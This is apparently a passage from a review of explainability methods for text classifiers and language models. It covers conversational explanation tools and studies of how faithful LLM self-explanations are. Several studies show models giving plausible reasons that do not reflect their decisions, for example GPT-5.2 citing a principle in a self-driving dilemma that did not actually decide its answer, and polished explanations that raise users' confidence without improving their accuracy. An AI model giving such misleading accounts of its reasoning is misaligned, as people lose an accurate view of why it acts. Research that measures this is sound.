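| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

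Fluent rewording helped very little, and whole sentences were far more useful than single tokens. This fits the argument for larger units in *CafGa*, although the reader here was a language model and the task was not classification. Putting scores into prose also cannot correct them, so if LIME has picked the wrong words, a well-written paragraph about them will be wrong too.

### Letting the reader ask questions

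A system can let readers ask questions about an explanation, so that its designers don't have to guess what readers want to know. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people from fields such as business, psychology and biology who had never worked on explainable AI. The study used image classifiers, so its results may not carry over to text. Each participant saw pictures highlighted by one of four explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. A third could question a chatbot that the researchers had trained to discuss such explanations, a third could question the general model it was based on, and a third spent 15 minutes rereading the material.

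Before and after this session, participants saw five pictures that three classifiers had labelled identically, along with each classifier's highlights. They had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. Averaged over the four methods, the rereading group went from 45% to 47% correct, the group with the general model from 46% to 54%, and the group with the trained chatbot from 46% to 67%. With the trained chatbot, accuracy rose from 36% to 52% for LIME and from 20% to 44% for integrated gradients. Each combination of group and method had only five people, so the figures for individual methods are uncertain.

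The result suggests that some of the trouble with highlights comes from readers not knowing what they mean, and that answering questions can help. But the researchers had chosen pictures where the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking highlights. This was reasonable for testing whether people could use informative explanations, but it taught them that a sensible-looking highlight means a good classifier, which the earlier tests showed isn't always true.

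Trust in the explanations also rose most among participants who used the trained chatbot, even though it gave some wrong answers. Annotators judged 80% to 87% of a sample of its answers factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for the general model.

Many of the 358 questions were about how the highlights worked, but some participants asked what would happen if an important part of an animal were hidden. A chatbot with information only about explanation methods would have to guess, unless it could run the classifier on a changed picture. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu describe an earlier system, TalkToModel, which applies explanation methods to the model when a user asks something like "Why was I denied a loan?" According to Zhang and colleagues, TalkToModel can handle only a limited set of questions. A forum that combined open-ended questions with tests of the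 classifier would let the comment's author ask about "Peter" and get the actual score, but he would have to think of asking.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model prompted to classify a text can also write a reason for its label. Such self-explanations are easy to produce, can describe combinations of words, and can compare the text with whatever the reader asks about, but they may not be faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes its explanation through the same process as its answer, without access to how it reached the answer, so the explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer.

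One test has the model predict its own behaviour. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own label would change. They gave each edited text back to the model and counted how often the label changed. On film reviews, averaged over three ways of prompting, the rate rose from 4% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest in the Llama family, and from 12% to 87% in the Qwen family. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 20% to 88% for Llama and from 51% to 94% for Qwen.

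The large models are therefore fairly good at finding an edit that changes the label, but the edit may change more of the text than it needs to. In the paper's illustration, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". If the label changes, a reader can't tell which of the replacements was necessary.

The prompts also affected how good an explanation looked. When the researchers had a model first list the words that caused its label and then edit only those, its edits were usually smaller and agreed better with human highlights, but they didn't change the label more reliably. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that changed the label fell from 94% to 83%. The better-looking explanations were less faithful, and a reader could not have known this from the text.

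Another test asks whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model. Older tests slipped a misleading hint into the question and checked whether the explanation mentioned it, but newer models fall for such hints less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee, and collected their yes/no answers and explanations. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a real case that differed in at most two details, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

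gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have replaced. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave better explanations, but closed models showed no clear trend, so newer models' explanations are not necessarily more faithful.

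Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, which is a reasonable reading and counts against the strongest doubts about introspection. But because the drop was small, most of the benefit came from what another capable model would have written about the same answer. Hong and Roth found something similar with step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

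In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle had not decided the answer, though it sounded sensible. However, Mayne and colleagues found no general tendency to conceal social bias. In their income task, changes in race or sex did not make misleading explanations more likely, while changes in education and occupation did.

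All these readers were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. They saw its answer to a related question, first alone and then with its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the answer they were predicting. In the wider set of tests with language models as readers, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger reader and 30 for the weaker one.

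If the town forum used a prompted model, it might give the comment's author the explanation "This tells a named person to watch his back, which is a threat." He could easily understand that, and it would be a good justification. To find out whether it also explains the model's decision, the forum would have to submit the same comment about Peter, and the one about Karim's bakery, and compare the model's answers with what the explanation implies.
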